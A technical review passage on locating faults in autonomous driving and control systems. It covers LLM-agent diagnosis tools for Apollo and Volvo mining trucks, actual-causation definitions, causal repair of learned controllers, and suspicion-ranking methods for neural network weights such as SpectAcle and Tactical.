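Errors spread between modules, so a module with an odd output may not be the one at fault. The agent decides whether the oddity is a source fault, an effect passed on from an earlier module, an attempt to compensate for another module's error, or a coincidence. It considers when the oddity appeared, what the module does, and how much of the failure the oddity would explain. HINT drops hypotheses that the evidence contradicts, refines the others where necessary, and repeats the process until it has a specific answer or no hypotheses left.

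The second phase searches the code of the chosen module. HINT first works out which tasks the module would have run in this scenario, and in what order, so that it can ignore the rest. For each task, one agent describes the intended behaviour using only the design documents, while another describes the actual behaviour using only the code. This separation prevents the code from influencing the description of the intended behaviour. Both agents fill in the same four fields: the goal, the conditions under which the task applies, the safety limits and the assumptions about the environment.

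HINT scores the mismatch in each field from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight for that field, and takes the largest result, *V*. It then adjusts for the quality of the evidence:

*S* = *p* + (*V* − *p*) × *R*₁ × *R*₂

Here *S* is the suspicion score of the task and *p* is 1 divided by the number of candidate tasks. *R*₁ measures how well the documents support the stated intent, and *R*₂ is the share of the relevant code that the agent read. With ten tasks, a mismatch of 0.9, and values of 0.8 and 0.9 for *R*₁ and *R*₂, the score is about 0.68. If poor documents reduce *R*₁ to 0.2, the score falls to about 0.24. HINT discards tasks that score below 0.3, so poor documentation can make it miss a serious mismatch. It spreads the scores of the remaining tasks over their functions to produce a ranked list.

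### An overtake that never happens

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a real Apollo bug. A car comes up behind a barely moving vehicle and stays there, even though it has plenty of room to overtake. It therefore fails the requirement to complete the drive.

The prediction module forecast that the slow vehicle would get in the way, and this forecast explains why the planning module decided to wait. Nothing in the vehicle's actual movement explains the forecast, so by HINT's criteria the error began in prediction and was passed on to planning.

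That still leaves more than 29,000 lines of code. The bug is in a filter meant to stop the car from being too cautious. The filter should remove any forecast in which a close vehicle changes lanes, on the assumption that the vehicle will stay in its lane. The faulty code checked only the distance and removed every forecast for a close vehicle, including the correct one. Later steps then had to choose from what was left. The repair adds a check that the forecast involves a lane change to the left or right. In HINT's terms, the code does not match the design on when the filter applies.

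### How well HINT works

The benchmark has 72 faulty versions of Apollo, run in the CARLA driving simulator. Zheng and colleagues injected the fault in 63 of them, for example by reversing a condition or removing a safety check. The other 9 contain real bugs from Apollo's public history. In every case the correct version passes the test and the faulty one fails it.

The main result is that HINT put the faulty class among the first five on its list for 77.8% of the real bugs, a measure called Class@5. A class is a unit of code that groups related functions. The score covers the whole process, so HINT had to find the module itself. Zheng and colleagues compared HINT with two versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both received the failure record, the documents and the code, and the second also had HINT's checking scripts. The table gives the number of cases in which each method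 put the faulty class in its top five.

| Method | Real bugs (of 9) | Injected faults (of 63) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5 | 18 |
| Claude Code with HINT's scripts | 4 | 35 |
| HINT | 7 | 42 |

On the real bugs, HINT beat Claude Code by two cases. With so few bugs, the 95% confidence interval for the 77.8% runs from about 40% to 97%. The injected faults give firmer evidence that HINT does better, but they also favour HINT because they include reversed conditions and missing safety checks, which are exactly what its four fields compare.

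Separate tests of the two phases help explain the result. HINT identified the right module for 8 of the 9 real bugs, and did better than two existing diagnosis methods on both sets. When every method was given the right module, HINT ranked the faulty class in its top five for 8 real bugs, compared with 5 for Claude Code and, among research tools, 4 for LocAgent and 3 for AutoFL. Without the written description of the scene, HINT identified the right module for 3 bugs instead of 8, so the language model apparently needs more than raw signals.

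Finding the right class still leaves much of the repair to do. A developer may have five classes to read, and Shaw and colleagues cite a study in which the average fix to a driving system changed 104 lines. It is unclear how often HINT ranks the right class first on the real bugs. The paper reports 4 of 9 for the whole process, but 2 of 9 for the complete system in the experiment that removed parts of it. The fixes for the real bugs may also have been in the language models' training data, because Apollo's history is public. That would help the baselines too, but all the scores could then be higher than they would be on private code.

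### Mining trucks: tickets and recordings

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by using private code and 12 past incidents involving Volvo's driverless mining trucks. An investigation of such an incident starts with a short report, which often gives the wrong time, and several gigabytes of recordings. The report may also suggest a cause, which can mislead a language model.

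Their system first finds the last normal moment and the first error, mostly with conventional software, and a language model condenses the evidence into a timeline. Several agents then investigate separately, each with a different method, such as building a tree of possible causes or tracing calls through the code. Only one agent sees the reporter's theory, and it must look for evidence both for and against that theory. An explanation ranks higher if several agents reach it independently.

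In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp with a dangerous drop, and in some repeat runs it drove onto the edge. The truck searches for impassable ground only below a certain speed, and briefly exceeding its speed limit had switched the search off. The person who reported the incident had noticed the excess speed and blamed the speed control. A single agent with the same model and tools as the larger system followed this theory in all three of its explanations. In the larger system, only one agent found the real cause. It had not seen the reporter's theory, and its explanation was ranked third.

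Overall, the system had the faulty file among its top three explanations in 10 of 12 incidents, compared with 8 for the single agent. It cost a median of $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. Two Volvo engineers judged whether any of the three explanations was correct. One accepted an explanation in 9 incidents and the other in 4. In three incidents, the system pointed to a file or module that the real fix had changed, but neither engineer accepted its account of what went wrong. Scores based on code location, such as HINT's, may therefore overstate how well a tool explains a failure.

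### When the faulty component is a network

All of these methods become less precise when the fault lies in a network's weights. The last column of the table is partly a judgement based on how each method works, because the experiments rarely test this case.

| Method | What it needs | Most precise answer | Likely answer for a faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Simulator, module messages, adjustable settings | One setting | A setting that masks the error |
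| Wan and colleagues | Simulator that can supply ideal outputs | One message | The network's wrong output |
| Bartocci and colleagues | Simulink model and STL requirement | A few blocks | The block containing the network |
| Zheng and colleagues | Recording, scenario, documents, source code | Ranked classes and functions | Code around the network |
| Seegers and colleagues | Incident report, recording, source code | Ranked explanations with code locations | Code around the network |

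HINT found its strongest evidence in differences between a design and its code. Such a comparison can't reveal bad weights in a neural network, because the code looks the same whether the weights are good or bad, and no design document gives the right values. HINT's benchmark has no perception faults. Zheng and colleagues treat driving systems that consist of one large network as a different problem. In such a system, ROCAS can find what triggered an accident, but not which module or setting was at fault.

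The mining-truck system builds its timeline from unusual events, so it can also miss a cause whose values stay within their normal range, as Seegers and colleagues warn. For example, a learned controller that brakes 0.2 seconds late may produce no unusual value until the gap is too small.

Shaw and colleagues say that once the search reaches a network, engineers need to record its exact input, output and state at the time of the failure and continue with methods made for networks. Narrowing the search to the network is fairly easy for the simulated cruise-control car. An engineer can feed the network the true distance and check that the brakes carry out its commands. If the run still fails, the engineer can replace the network with the conventional controller used to train it. If the run then passes, the network is the part to change, but it is still unclear which of its outputs before the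 violation onset mattered.

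## Finding the control decisions that caused the violation

Once engineers know that the network is at fault, they can look for the decisions that led to the violation. In the cruise-control run, the gap falls below 10 metres at about 2.3 seconds, but the decisions just before that moment were correct. The controller had been braking since 1.2 seconds at 5 metres per second squared, which we assume is the most the brakes can deliver. The mistake came earlier, while the gap still met the requirement.

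### The last moment to brake

Full braking from a closing speed of *v* uses up *v*²/10 metres of gap before the cars stop closing. The car can therefore avoid the violation only as long as

gap ≥ 10 + *v*²/10

| Time (s) | Closing speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Gap needed (m) | Best robustness still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 19 | 20 | −1 |
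| 1.2 | 10 | 18 | 20 | −2 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 11.6 | 13.6 | −2 |

The controller can still keep the gap at 10 metres at 1.0 seconds but not at 1.1 seconds, although the gap will stay above 10 metres for more than another second. The last column stops falling from 1.2 seconds because the controller's actions are then the best possible.

Control theorists generalise this inequality. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) calls a set of states controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some decision keeps the system safe for the next step and inside the set. The largest such set is the viability kernel. For the cruise-control car, the kernel consists of the states that satisfy the inequality, and in this run the car leaves it just after 1.0 seconds. Some repair methods with formal guarantees look for the point of exit by stepping back through reachable sets.

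The last moment depends on what is available to rescue the system. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns learned controllers for mobile networks, points out that a state can lie within the safety limits even though the backup controller cannot recover from it. If the car had emergency brakes that could slow it at 6.25 metres per second squared, the last moment would be at 1.2 seconds. With the worn brakes from the previous section, it would be at 0.7 seconds.

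Most systems have no such simple formula, but engineers with a simulator can replay the run up to a chosen moment and then hand over to the best available controller. If the violation can be avoided from one moment, it can be avoided from every earlier one, since repeating the recorded decisions leads to the same state. Engineers can therefore search for the last such moment by repeatedly halving the interval, which would take about five replays for the 24 decisions before the onset. If the substitute controller avoids the violation, that proves it was still avoidable at that point, but a failure may only mean that the controller was not good enough.

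*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) uses a similar test, also for communication networks. The test marks a state as risky only if a reference controller does better from there, so that hopeless conditions do not count against the learned controller. It also records whether the learned controller was too aggressive or too cautious. With full braking as the reference and robustness as the score, the test would mark all twelve decisions not to brake and none from 1.2 seconds onwards. The marked decisions would include the one at 1.1 seconds, when braking could have reduced the violation but not prevented it.

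### What counts as a cause

The simplest test of a cause is whether the failure would have happened without it. None of the twelve decisions passes this test on its own, although together they clearly caused the failure. Switching any one of them to braking, with the other commands unchanged, gives a minimum gap of between 9 and 9.55 metres, which is still a violation.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation that can deal with such cases. It concerns the causes of one particular event, rather than what usually causes events of that kind. Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, applies a later version by Halpern to robots controlled by large neural networks. Under this version, a set of decisions *X* is an actual cause of a violation φ if three conditions hold:

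- The decisions and the violation both occurred.
- Changing the decisions removes the violation, if necessary while holding some other facts as they were in the run.
- No smaller set of decisions meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is written

[*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*\*] ¬φ

This means that if engineers set *X* to some new value *x*′, hold the other facts *W* at their recorded values *w*\* and run the system again, the violation does not occur.

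By this definition, any pair of the twelve decisions is an actual cause, so one failure has 66 causes. Measures of responsibility do not narrow them down. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives each element a score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest set that contains it and whose removal prevents the failure. In the car example, each of the twelve decisions scores 1/2.

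Holding other facts fixed can also identify a cause that is useless as a repair. Suppose the network brakes whenever the gap is 18 metres or less, and an engineer forces it to brake for the first 0.2 seconds, which cuts the closing speed to 9 metres per second. If all later commands stay as recorded, braking resumes at 1.2 seconds and the smallest gap is 11 metres. But if the network is free to react, the larger gap delays braking until 1.4 seconds and the smallest gap is 9.2 metres. Correcting the two decisions made in the first 0.2 seconds therefore does not prevent the violation, although they are an actual cause of it.

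Ko shows the same problem in a simulated robot that moves at 1 metre per second towards a person 2 metres away and must not come within 0.3 metres of them. One part of its controller wrongly blocks braking, and another speeds the robot up whenever it is too slow. Correcting the blocking part at a single time step only delays the violation by 0.1 seconds. Correcting it throughout the run slows the robot to 0.5 metres per second, but the robot still gets too close at 3.3 seconds. The violation disappears only if the part that speeds the robot up is also held at zero. The blocking part is therefore an actual cause, but a repair has to change both parts. This is a toy example with two known causes, and the paper has no experiments on real robots.

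### Causal repair, step by step

*Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) avoids this difficulty by changing the controller's behaviour instead of single decisions. A behaviour is a rule, such as "at this position and speed, push right with this force", that applies whenever the system is in that state. The method tests each candidate change in the full loop, so the test includes the controller's later reactions. It needs no access to the weights, and its search for a cause also produces a repair.

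They tested it on mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car starts at the bottom of a valley and must reach a point on the right-hand hill within 110 time steps. The engine is too weak to climb directly, so the car must first back up the left-hand hill to gain speed. A small neural network reads the position and speed and outputs a force between −1 and 1. From the chosen starting point, it fails to reach the target in time. The method then works as follows:

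1. **Tabulate the network.** Divide the possible inputs into cells and the outputs into bins, and record which bin each cell leads to. Keep halving the cells and bins until each cell leads to a single bin and a car driven by the table fails as the original did. For mountain car, this gave 18 position intervals and 14 speed intervals, or 252 cells, with 20 output bins.
2. **Encode the table as yes-or-no statements.** For each cell there are 20 statements of the form "the output is at least in bin *k*", which makes 5,040 in total. A simulation determines how the outcome depends on them. Moving a cell's output by one bin changes one statement and moving it by five bins changes five, so the number of changed statements reflects the size of the change.
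3. **Search for a table that works.** Fill all 252 cells with random outputs, simulate the car, and repeat until it reaches the target.
4. **Undo unnecessary changes.** Move the working table back towards the original, one statement at a time. Keep each step only if the car still reaches the target. The differences that remain are the proposed cause.
5. **Decode and substitute.** Turn the statements back into a table of outputs and use it as the controller.

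Lu and colleagues use an older version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, which allows facts outside the proposed cause to take values that did not occur in the run. This makes no difference here, because the method changes only the proposed cause.

### What the mountain-car test found

The random search found three working tables. After step 4, all three brought the car to the target in time from that starting point.

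The diagnosis was less precise. In the repair that Lu and colleagues describe in detail, 153 of the 252 cells differ from the original controller, and they name the outputs in all 153 as the actual cause. This set cannot be minimal, because a run of 110 steps uses at most 110 cells, so at least 43 of the changes could be undone without affecting the repaired run. They probably remain because the algorithm tries to undo each change only once. A change may matter when it is tested but stop mattering after later steps of the algorithm put the car on a different path. A second pass could remove the unused cells, but there might still be a smaller set that the algorithm can reach only by undoing several changes at once.

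Step 4 ran 1,231 simulations in 9,149 seconds, or about two and a half hours. A version that jumps halfway back and then adjusts needed 880 simulations and 4,965 seconds. Simulation took up nearly all of this time. Lu and colleagues do not report how long the random search in step 3 took.

That search also needs a rule for giving up. If the engineer wants 95% confidence that fewer than one random table in a thousand works, the rule requires

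*N* = (1/0.001 − 1) × 1.96² ≈ 3,838

failures in a row. The method then concludes that the cause probably lies outside the controller. This is a weak inference, as Lu and colleagues partly acknowledge. There are 20²⁵² possible tables, or about 10³²⁸, so even a tiny share could include an enormous number of working controllers. Good controllers are also far from random, since they usually give similar outputs in similar states. A search that started from the failing network, or from a conventional controller, would be a better test of whether the network can be repaired.

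### Coarse tables and competing causes

A simple table for the cruise-control car shows how the result depends on cell size. Suppose the table depends only on the gap, and the network brakes at 18 metres or less. With cells 4 metres wide, the network brakes in only part of the cell from 16 to 20 metres. If the table assigns braking to that whole cell, the car passes and there is no failure to explain. If it assigns no braking there, the gap shrinks to 6 metres instead of 8. Cells 2 metres wide avoid the problem because 18 metres is then a cell boundary.

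Using finer cells increases their number faster when the network has more inputs. With 15 intervals for each of its five inputs, the benchmark cruise-control network would need about 760,000 cells. Leaving out the set speed and the desired time gap, which are constant, reduces this to 3,375, still 13 times as many as for mountain car.

Even a good table can have many competing causes. With 2-metre cells, the car does not brake in any of the six cells between 18 and 30 metres. Switching any one of them to braking prevents the violation and leaves a smallest gap of 10 to 10.7 metres. An engineer would probably choose the cell from 18 to 20 metres, because the car then brakes only when it has to. Braking between 28 and 30 metres also prevents the violation, but it would slow the car unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. The definition does not rank the six cells, so choosing one requires judging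 which behaviour is worth keeping.

The scene around a car can also contain competing causes, as in the earlier example of obstacle sets that are each enough to cause a crash. Yaacov and colleagues look for a set of obstacles whose removal prevents the crash. In one simulated crash, removing obstacle 3 changes nothing, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are enough without it, but removing 1 and 3 together prevents the crash. They call such a set a necessary explanation and argue that it is the right kind of explanation for repair. With 19 obstacles, finding one by trying every set in order of size took between 286 and 3,169 simulations, depending on the track, and a search guided by responsibility scores took between 110 and 2,305.

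They count a failure as avoided when the car no longer fails in the same way, so hitting a different obstacle would count as avoiding it. This makes sense when the aim is to explain one crash. Elimelech and colleagues show a case in which the car still crashes after one obstacle is removed, but into another, so the remaining obstacles do not explain the original crash. For a repair, however, either crash is unacceptable, so engineers need to check the whole requirement.

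### One failure and one simulator

Lu and colleagues repair the controller for a single starting state and warn that it may fail from others. For example, the repaired cruise-control car starts braking at a gap of 20 metres and barely passes at a closing speed of 10 metres per second. But at 12 metres per second it needs 14.4 metres to stop closing, so the gap shrinks to 5.6 metres or less. The repair moved a single threshold, but the correct threshold depends on the speed. Several failures at different speeds would have revealed this.

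The simulator must also be accurate, because every counterfactual run happens only in simulation. With the worn brakes from the previous section, a repair that brakes at 20 metres would pass in simulation but let the real gap shrink to 7 metres. Lu and colleagues assume an exact model without randomness, and Ko assumes that engineers can replay the incident in a deterministic simulator.

In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025) drop the assumption that the system has no randomness. They define a cause as something that makes failure more probable than in comparable runs without it. In their mountain-car example, the car fails through the suspect state with probability 0.345 and by other routes with probability 0.15. They speed up the search by grouping similar states, but this can hide the cause. When the suspect state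 shares a group with two others, the method can guarantee a probability of only 0.1, so it finds no cause until it splits the group. For a conventional F-16 autopilot with 13,842 states, grouping cut the search from 9,582 seconds to 396. But they generated the transition probabilities at random instead of measuring them, so the experiments test the method's speed more than its diagnoses.

### Using recorded runs instead

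Engineers who already have many recorded runs can search them for counterfactuals. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2024) does this to look for a controller's earliest bad decision. It takes a failing run and searches for a passing run in which the controller made a different decision from the same state. It then checks that similar runs with the suspect decision also fail.

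Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour give the example of a simulated lunar lander. Two runs reach the same position to the left of the landing pad. In one, the controller fires the left engine, moves back to the right and lands on the pad. In the other, it fires the main engine and misses. They conclude that firing the main engine caused the failure. Their method handled 80,000 recorded runs in under 250 seconds, while a direct search without grouping reached the 20-minute time limit at 55,000 runs.

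Comparing recorded runs is fast, but it leaves the cause less certain. The runs came from more than 570 different networks, so two runs that differ at one decision may also differ at every later one, and any of those differences could explain the outcome. The comparison also covers position and speed but not the lander's angle, so states treated as the same may differ in a way that matters. Restoring the exact state in a simulator and changing only the suspect decision could resolve both problems. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour also omit the condition that a cause must be minimal.

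The earliest difference between the failing run and a passing run may come before the last chance to avoid the failure. If the only passing run in the cruise-control data starts braking at 0.8 seconds, the comparison points to 0.8 seconds, even though the car could have waited until 1.0. More passing runs, especially near misses, would help locate the last chance more precisely.

Even when engineers locate a bad decision precisely, the whole network produced it. Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the network with a table. Engineers who want to keep the network have to find which weights produced the bad decision, and those weights also help produce the good ones.

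## Ranking neurons and weights by suspicion

Researchers have adapted a statistical method from ordinary debugging to find the weights behind a network's bad decisions. The original method compares how often each part of a program runs in failing and passing tests, then ranks the parts by how closely their activity matches the failures.

### Suspicion scores for ordinary code

The method is called spectrum-based fault localisation. It relies on the fact that a faulty line of code normally causes a failure only in tests that execute it. Engineers run a test suite, record which lines each test executes, and keep four counts for every line:

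- *ef*, the failing tests that executed the line
- *nf*, the failing tests that did not
- *ep*, the passing tests that executed the line
- *np*, the passing tests that did not

These counts are the line's execution spectrum. A formula turns them into a suspiciousness score, and engineers read the lines with the highest scores first. One common formula is the Jaccard score:

Jaccard = *ef* / (*ef* + *nf* + *ep*)

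Suppose a hand-written cruise controller fails 10 of 100 tests. The line that reads the distance sensor runs in every test, so its score is 10/100, or 0.1. Another line, which handles hard braking by the car ahead, runs in 9 of the failing tests and 6 of the passing ones. Its score is 9/(9 + 1 + 6), or about 0.56. The second line is a sensible place to start, though it may only run in the same situations as the faulty one.

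Researchers first have to decide what it means for a weight or neuron to be "active", because nearly every weight in a neural network takes part in every decision, whereas a line of code either runs or does not.

### From code to classifiers

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applied the method to neurons in image classifiers. It counted a neuron as active when its output exceeded a threshold, and treated correct and incorrect classifications as passing and failing tests. It looked for groups of suspicious neurons because a network's answer combines the outputs of many neurons, so finding a single defective one "has limited value".

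They had no known faulty neurons to check their results against, so they used an indirect test. They took images that the network classified correctly and altered them slightly to raise the outputs of the suspicious neurons. In one network that reads handwritten digits, they targeted ten of the 150 hidden neurons. Accuracy on the altered images fell to between 20% and 23%, depending on the scoring formula, compared with 75% when they targeted ten random neurons. On networks that classify photographs, only two of the three formulas beat random choice.

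This test shows that the suspicious neurons strongly influence the answer. It is weaker evidence that they were badly trained, because forcing up the output of an important, well-trained neuron could also cause mistakes.

Arachne, a later repair tool for classifiers, ranks individual weights. Lyu and colleagues describe its localisation step as combining two measures. The first is how strongly a weight affects the network's error, which engineers can compute only if they know the correct answer for each input. The second, forward impact, is how much the weight contributes to the output. Engineers can compute forward impact without knowing the correct answer, so it also works for a controller.

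### How SpectAcle scores a weight

SpectAcle combines forward impact with the four counts. Lyu and colleagues assume that the network caused the violation, so engineers must first rule out the sensors, the brakes and the rest of the system. The method has five steps.

**1. The method runs the tests.** It keeps all the network's decisions up to the end time *T* for each passing run, but only those up to the violation onset τ for each failing run.

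**2. Compute the forward impact of every weight at every decision.** Suppose a weight *w* carries the output *o* of one neuron to a second neuron. Its forward impact is

| *w* *o* / Σ|*w*ₘ *o*ₘ| × ∂*c*/∂*n* |

The sum covers everything the second neuron receives from the previous layer, so the fraction is this weight's share of the neuron's input. The last term is the rate at which the control decision *c* changes with the second neuron's output *n*. For example, suppose a neuron receives outputs of 2 and 1 through weights of 0.5 and −3. The products are 1 and −3, so the shares are 1/4 and −3/4. If the commanded acceleration changes by 0.4 for each unit of the neuron's output, the two forward impacts are 0.1 and 0.3.

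3. In each hidden layer, the *k* weights with the highest forward impact count as active for that decision, and the rest count as inactive.

**4. Adding up the four counts.** SpectAcle counts decisions, whereas the method for ordinary code counts tests. A run that fails early has fewer decisions before the failure's onset, so SpectAcle scales up its counts until the run contributes as much as a full-length passing run.

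**5. Compute the suspiciousness score.** Lyu and colleagues tried five formulas, including Jaccard. The one that worked best for SpectAcle was

Kulczynski2 = ½ × [*ef* / (*ef* + *nf*) + *ef* / (*ef* + *ep*)]

The first fraction is the share of decisions in failing runs for which the weight was active. The second is the share of the weight's active decisions that came from failing runs. A weight's score is near 1 only when both fractions are high.

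SpectAcle has two versions, which differ in step 4. The unweighted version uses a constant window, so every decision before the onset counts equally. The weighted version uses a Hamming window, a curve borrowed from signal processing, to give later decisions more influence:

Ω(*t*) = 0.54 − 0.46 cos(π*t*/τ)

The Hamming window rises from 0.08 at the start of the run to 1 at the onset. The scaling factor for a failing run is *T*/τ with the constant window and *T*/(0.54τ) with the Hamming window, because the Hamming window's average height is 0.54.

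The weighted version assumes that bad decisions tend to come shortly before the violation. This assumption is wrong for the late-braking run, where the mistakes came early. The twelve correct decisions to brake would get about 78% of the total emphasis, and the twelve earlier decisions that caused the failure would get 22%.

### An example with two weights

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the unweighted version with a network that has one hidden layer and two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂. Of the two runs, one passes and the other violates the requirement at the third of four time steps. The table gives the forward impacts.

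| Run | Weight | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | *w*₁ | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Passing | *w*₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Failing | *w*₁ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |
| Failing | *w*₂ | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 | – |

With *k* = 1, only the weight with the higher impact at each step counts as active. In the passing run, *w*₁ is active three times and *w*₂ once. In the failing run, *w*₂ is active all three times. The failing run has three steps and the passing run has four, so the failing run's counts are multiplied by 4/3, which raises the count for *w*₂ from 3 to 4.

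| Weight | *ep* | *np* | *ef* | *nf* | Jaccard | Kulczynski2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| *w*₂ | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

SpectAcle therefore reports *w*₂ as the suspicious weight.

The example also shows why the top-*k* rule helps. If a weight counted as active whenever its forward impact was above zero, *w*₁ would be active at every step except the first of the failing run, and *w*₂ would be active at every step. Their Jaccard scores would be 0.33 and 0.5, much closer than under the top-*k* rule.

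But the low score for *w*₁ could be wrong. This weight dominates the passing run and contributes little to the failing one. If *w*₁ is supposed to carry the signal to brake, the car may have failed because *w*₁ was too weak, and SpectAcle would then give the faulty weight the lowest possible score. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron's failure to activate can cause a wrong decision and leave this case to future work.

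### Testing SpectAcle on injected faults

Lyu and colleagues started with 13 benchmarks, each a working controller paired with a requirement. The controllers ran four simulated plants: the cruise-control car, an engine's fuel supply, a steam condenser and a water tank. The networks had between 18 and 675 weights. These totals generally match the number of connections between hidden layers, so the experiments apparently left out biases and the weights into the first hidden layer and out of the last.

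To create a fault, the researchers replaced one weight with a random value from a range that extended 50% beyond the smallest and largest weights in the original network. If the altered controller did not pass between 10% and 90% of its tests, they tried another value, up to 20 times per weight. They then combined single faults to make controllers with two to five altered weights, with some exceptions for the condenser. This gave 6,067 faulty versions, of which 574 had a single altered weight.

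This procedure may have made the faults easier to find. The 13 benchmarks had about 5,000 weights that could be altered, and roughly nine in ten produced no usable single fault. Many of those weights probably had too little influence to make the car or the tank fail, so the faults lie mostly in influential weights, and forward impact measures influence. Random replacement values also tend to be large, because trained weights usually cluster near zero. A ranking by average forward impact, or even by the size of each weight, might therefore beat random choice without using the test results, but neither was among the baselines.

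Lyu and colleagues compared SpectAcle with two other baselines. One picked weights at random. The other, the activation baseline, used the same counts and formulas as SpectAcle but treated any weight with a forward impact above zero as active, which is similar to DeepFault's approach.

For each method, they measured the share of altered weights that appeared in the top part of the ranking. The table gives this detection rate, averaged over all list lengths up to 20% of the network's weights. The figures are for Kulczynski2 and the weighted version of both methods, with *k* set to 20% of the number of weights that had any impact. Random choice scores about 10%.

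| Plant and requirement | Weights in network | SpectAcle | Activation baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, distance and speed limits | 200 | 21% | 10% |
| Cruise control, recovery within 5 seconds | 200 | 31% | 21% |
| Cruise control, distance and speed limits | 450 | 18% | 19% |
| Cruise control, recovery within 5 seconds | 450 | 15% | 27% |
| Fuel control, limit on fuel-mix error | 450 | 22% | 17% |
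| Fuel control, recovery within 1.5 seconds | 450 | 18% | 15% |
| Fuel control, limit on fuel-mix error | 675 | 37% | 26% |
| Fuel control, recovery within 1.5 seconds | 675 | 28% | 19% |
| Steam condenser | 300 | 35% | 22% |
| Steam condenser | 675 | 61% | 27% |
| Steam condenser, network with memory | 18 | 60% | 13% |
| Water tank | 50 | 23% | 17% |
| Water tank | 450 | 31% | 17% |

SpectAcle beat random choice on every benchmark and averaged 31% across the table, compared with 19% for the activation baseline. Lyu and colleagues conclude that it can detect most of the faults, though for many of these systems that requires a long list of candidates.

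The clearest exception is the larger cruise-control network with the recovery requirement, where the activation baseline averaged 27% and the best SpectAcle setting reached 22%. SpectAcle improved on this benchmark as *k* increased and more weights counted as active, perhaps because some of the altered weights mattered without ranking near the top of their layer. Across all benchmarks, however, low values of *k* worked better, and 20% was the best of the five settings.

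### Does the timing of decisions matter?

Lyu and colleagues compared the two versions of SpectAcle, giving both the same benchmark, *k*, formula and list length each time. The weighted version was better in 62.9% of comparisons, worse in 31.8% and equal in the rest. They take this to confirm that decisions close to the violation deserve more emphasis.

The gain is very small, though. At the settings used in the table, the average detection rate is 30.8% with weighting and 30.5% without. On four of the 13 benchmarks, including all three condenser networks, the unweighted version did better more often than the weighted one. The condenser's requirement applies only between 30 and 35 seconds, so the controller could make its mistakes well before any violation can begin. That might explain why emphasising late decisions did not help there.

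### False alarms and running time

Most weights on a SpectAcle list are not faulty. In a network with 450 weights, a list of the top 20% has 90 entries. No controller had more than five altered weights, so at least 85 of the 90 are false alarms even if the ranking is perfect.

Lyu and colleagues also measured the false discovery rate, the share of listed weights that nobody had altered, and summarised it over all list lengths up to 20% of the weights. For the larger cruise-control network with the distance and speed requirement, SpectAcle scored 0.968 and random choice 0.972, while a perfect ranking would have scored 0.860. An engineer inspecting the listed weights one by one would hardly notice the improvement over guessing. The list is better suited to automatic repair, because a search that adjusts many weights at once can still work with more false alarms.

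Producing the list takes only about nine minutes. Running the 100 tests takes about five minutes, computing forward impacts took 190 seconds on average, and computing the counts and scores took 42 seconds.

### A repair test that used the answers

Lyu and colleagues then checked whether the suspicious weights were useful for repair. They chose 12 faulty controllers, three for each plant, with one, three or five altered weights. A program searched for new values for the weights on SpectAcle's list. The safety rate reached 100% in 11 of the 12 systems. In the other, a fuel controller with five altered weights, it rose from 53% to 82%.

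These results overstate what an engineer could expect, because Lyu and colleagues chose the lists knowing which weights had been altered. For each controller, they picked the shortest list from any version of SpectAcle that contained every altered weight. The search could therefore always repair the controller by restoring the original values. An engineer with a real failure would not know which version to trust or how long the list should be.

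They also used the same 100 tests to find the suspicious weights, guide the repair and compute the final safety rate, so a repair that fits those tests too closely would still score 100%. They did not try repairing the controllers by changing randomly chosen weights. The experiment therefore shows that the search can usually fix a controller when its list contains the faulty weights, but gives little evidence of how well SpectAcle supplies such a list.

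### Tactical: patterns of activity over time

Tactical, a second tool by Lyu and colleagues, ranks whole neurons and counts runs, whereas SpectAcle counts decisions. A neuron is active in a run if its output shows a certain pattern at least once. In a failing run, the pattern must appear before the violation begins.

The tool offers eight such patterns, called temporal activation criteria, in three classes. Instant criteria apply to a single moment, persistent criteria require a condition to hold for a whole interval, and differential criteria depend on how the output changes. The last column of the table gives the average detection rate across 12 benchmarks and seven scoring formulas, again for lists of up to 20%. Random choice scores 10%.

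| Class | A neuron is active if its output... | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | exceeds a threshold | 20% |
| Instant | is among the *k* highest in its layer | 18% |
| Persistent | stays above a threshold for the interval | 19% |
| Persistent | stays among the *k* highest for the interval | 17% |
| Differential | rises by more than a threshold within the interval | 21% |
| Differential | falls by more than a threshold within the interval | 18% |
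| Differential | rises steadily throughout the interval | 19% |
| Differential | falls steadily throughout the interval | 17% |

Lyu and colleagues made 3,504 faulty controllers for this study, each with one to three altered weights, and counted a neuron as faulty if one of its weights had been altered. They used a fifth of the controllers to choose thresholds and intervals, and the rest to compare the criteria. The results are more trustworthy because they tuned and tested on different controllers.

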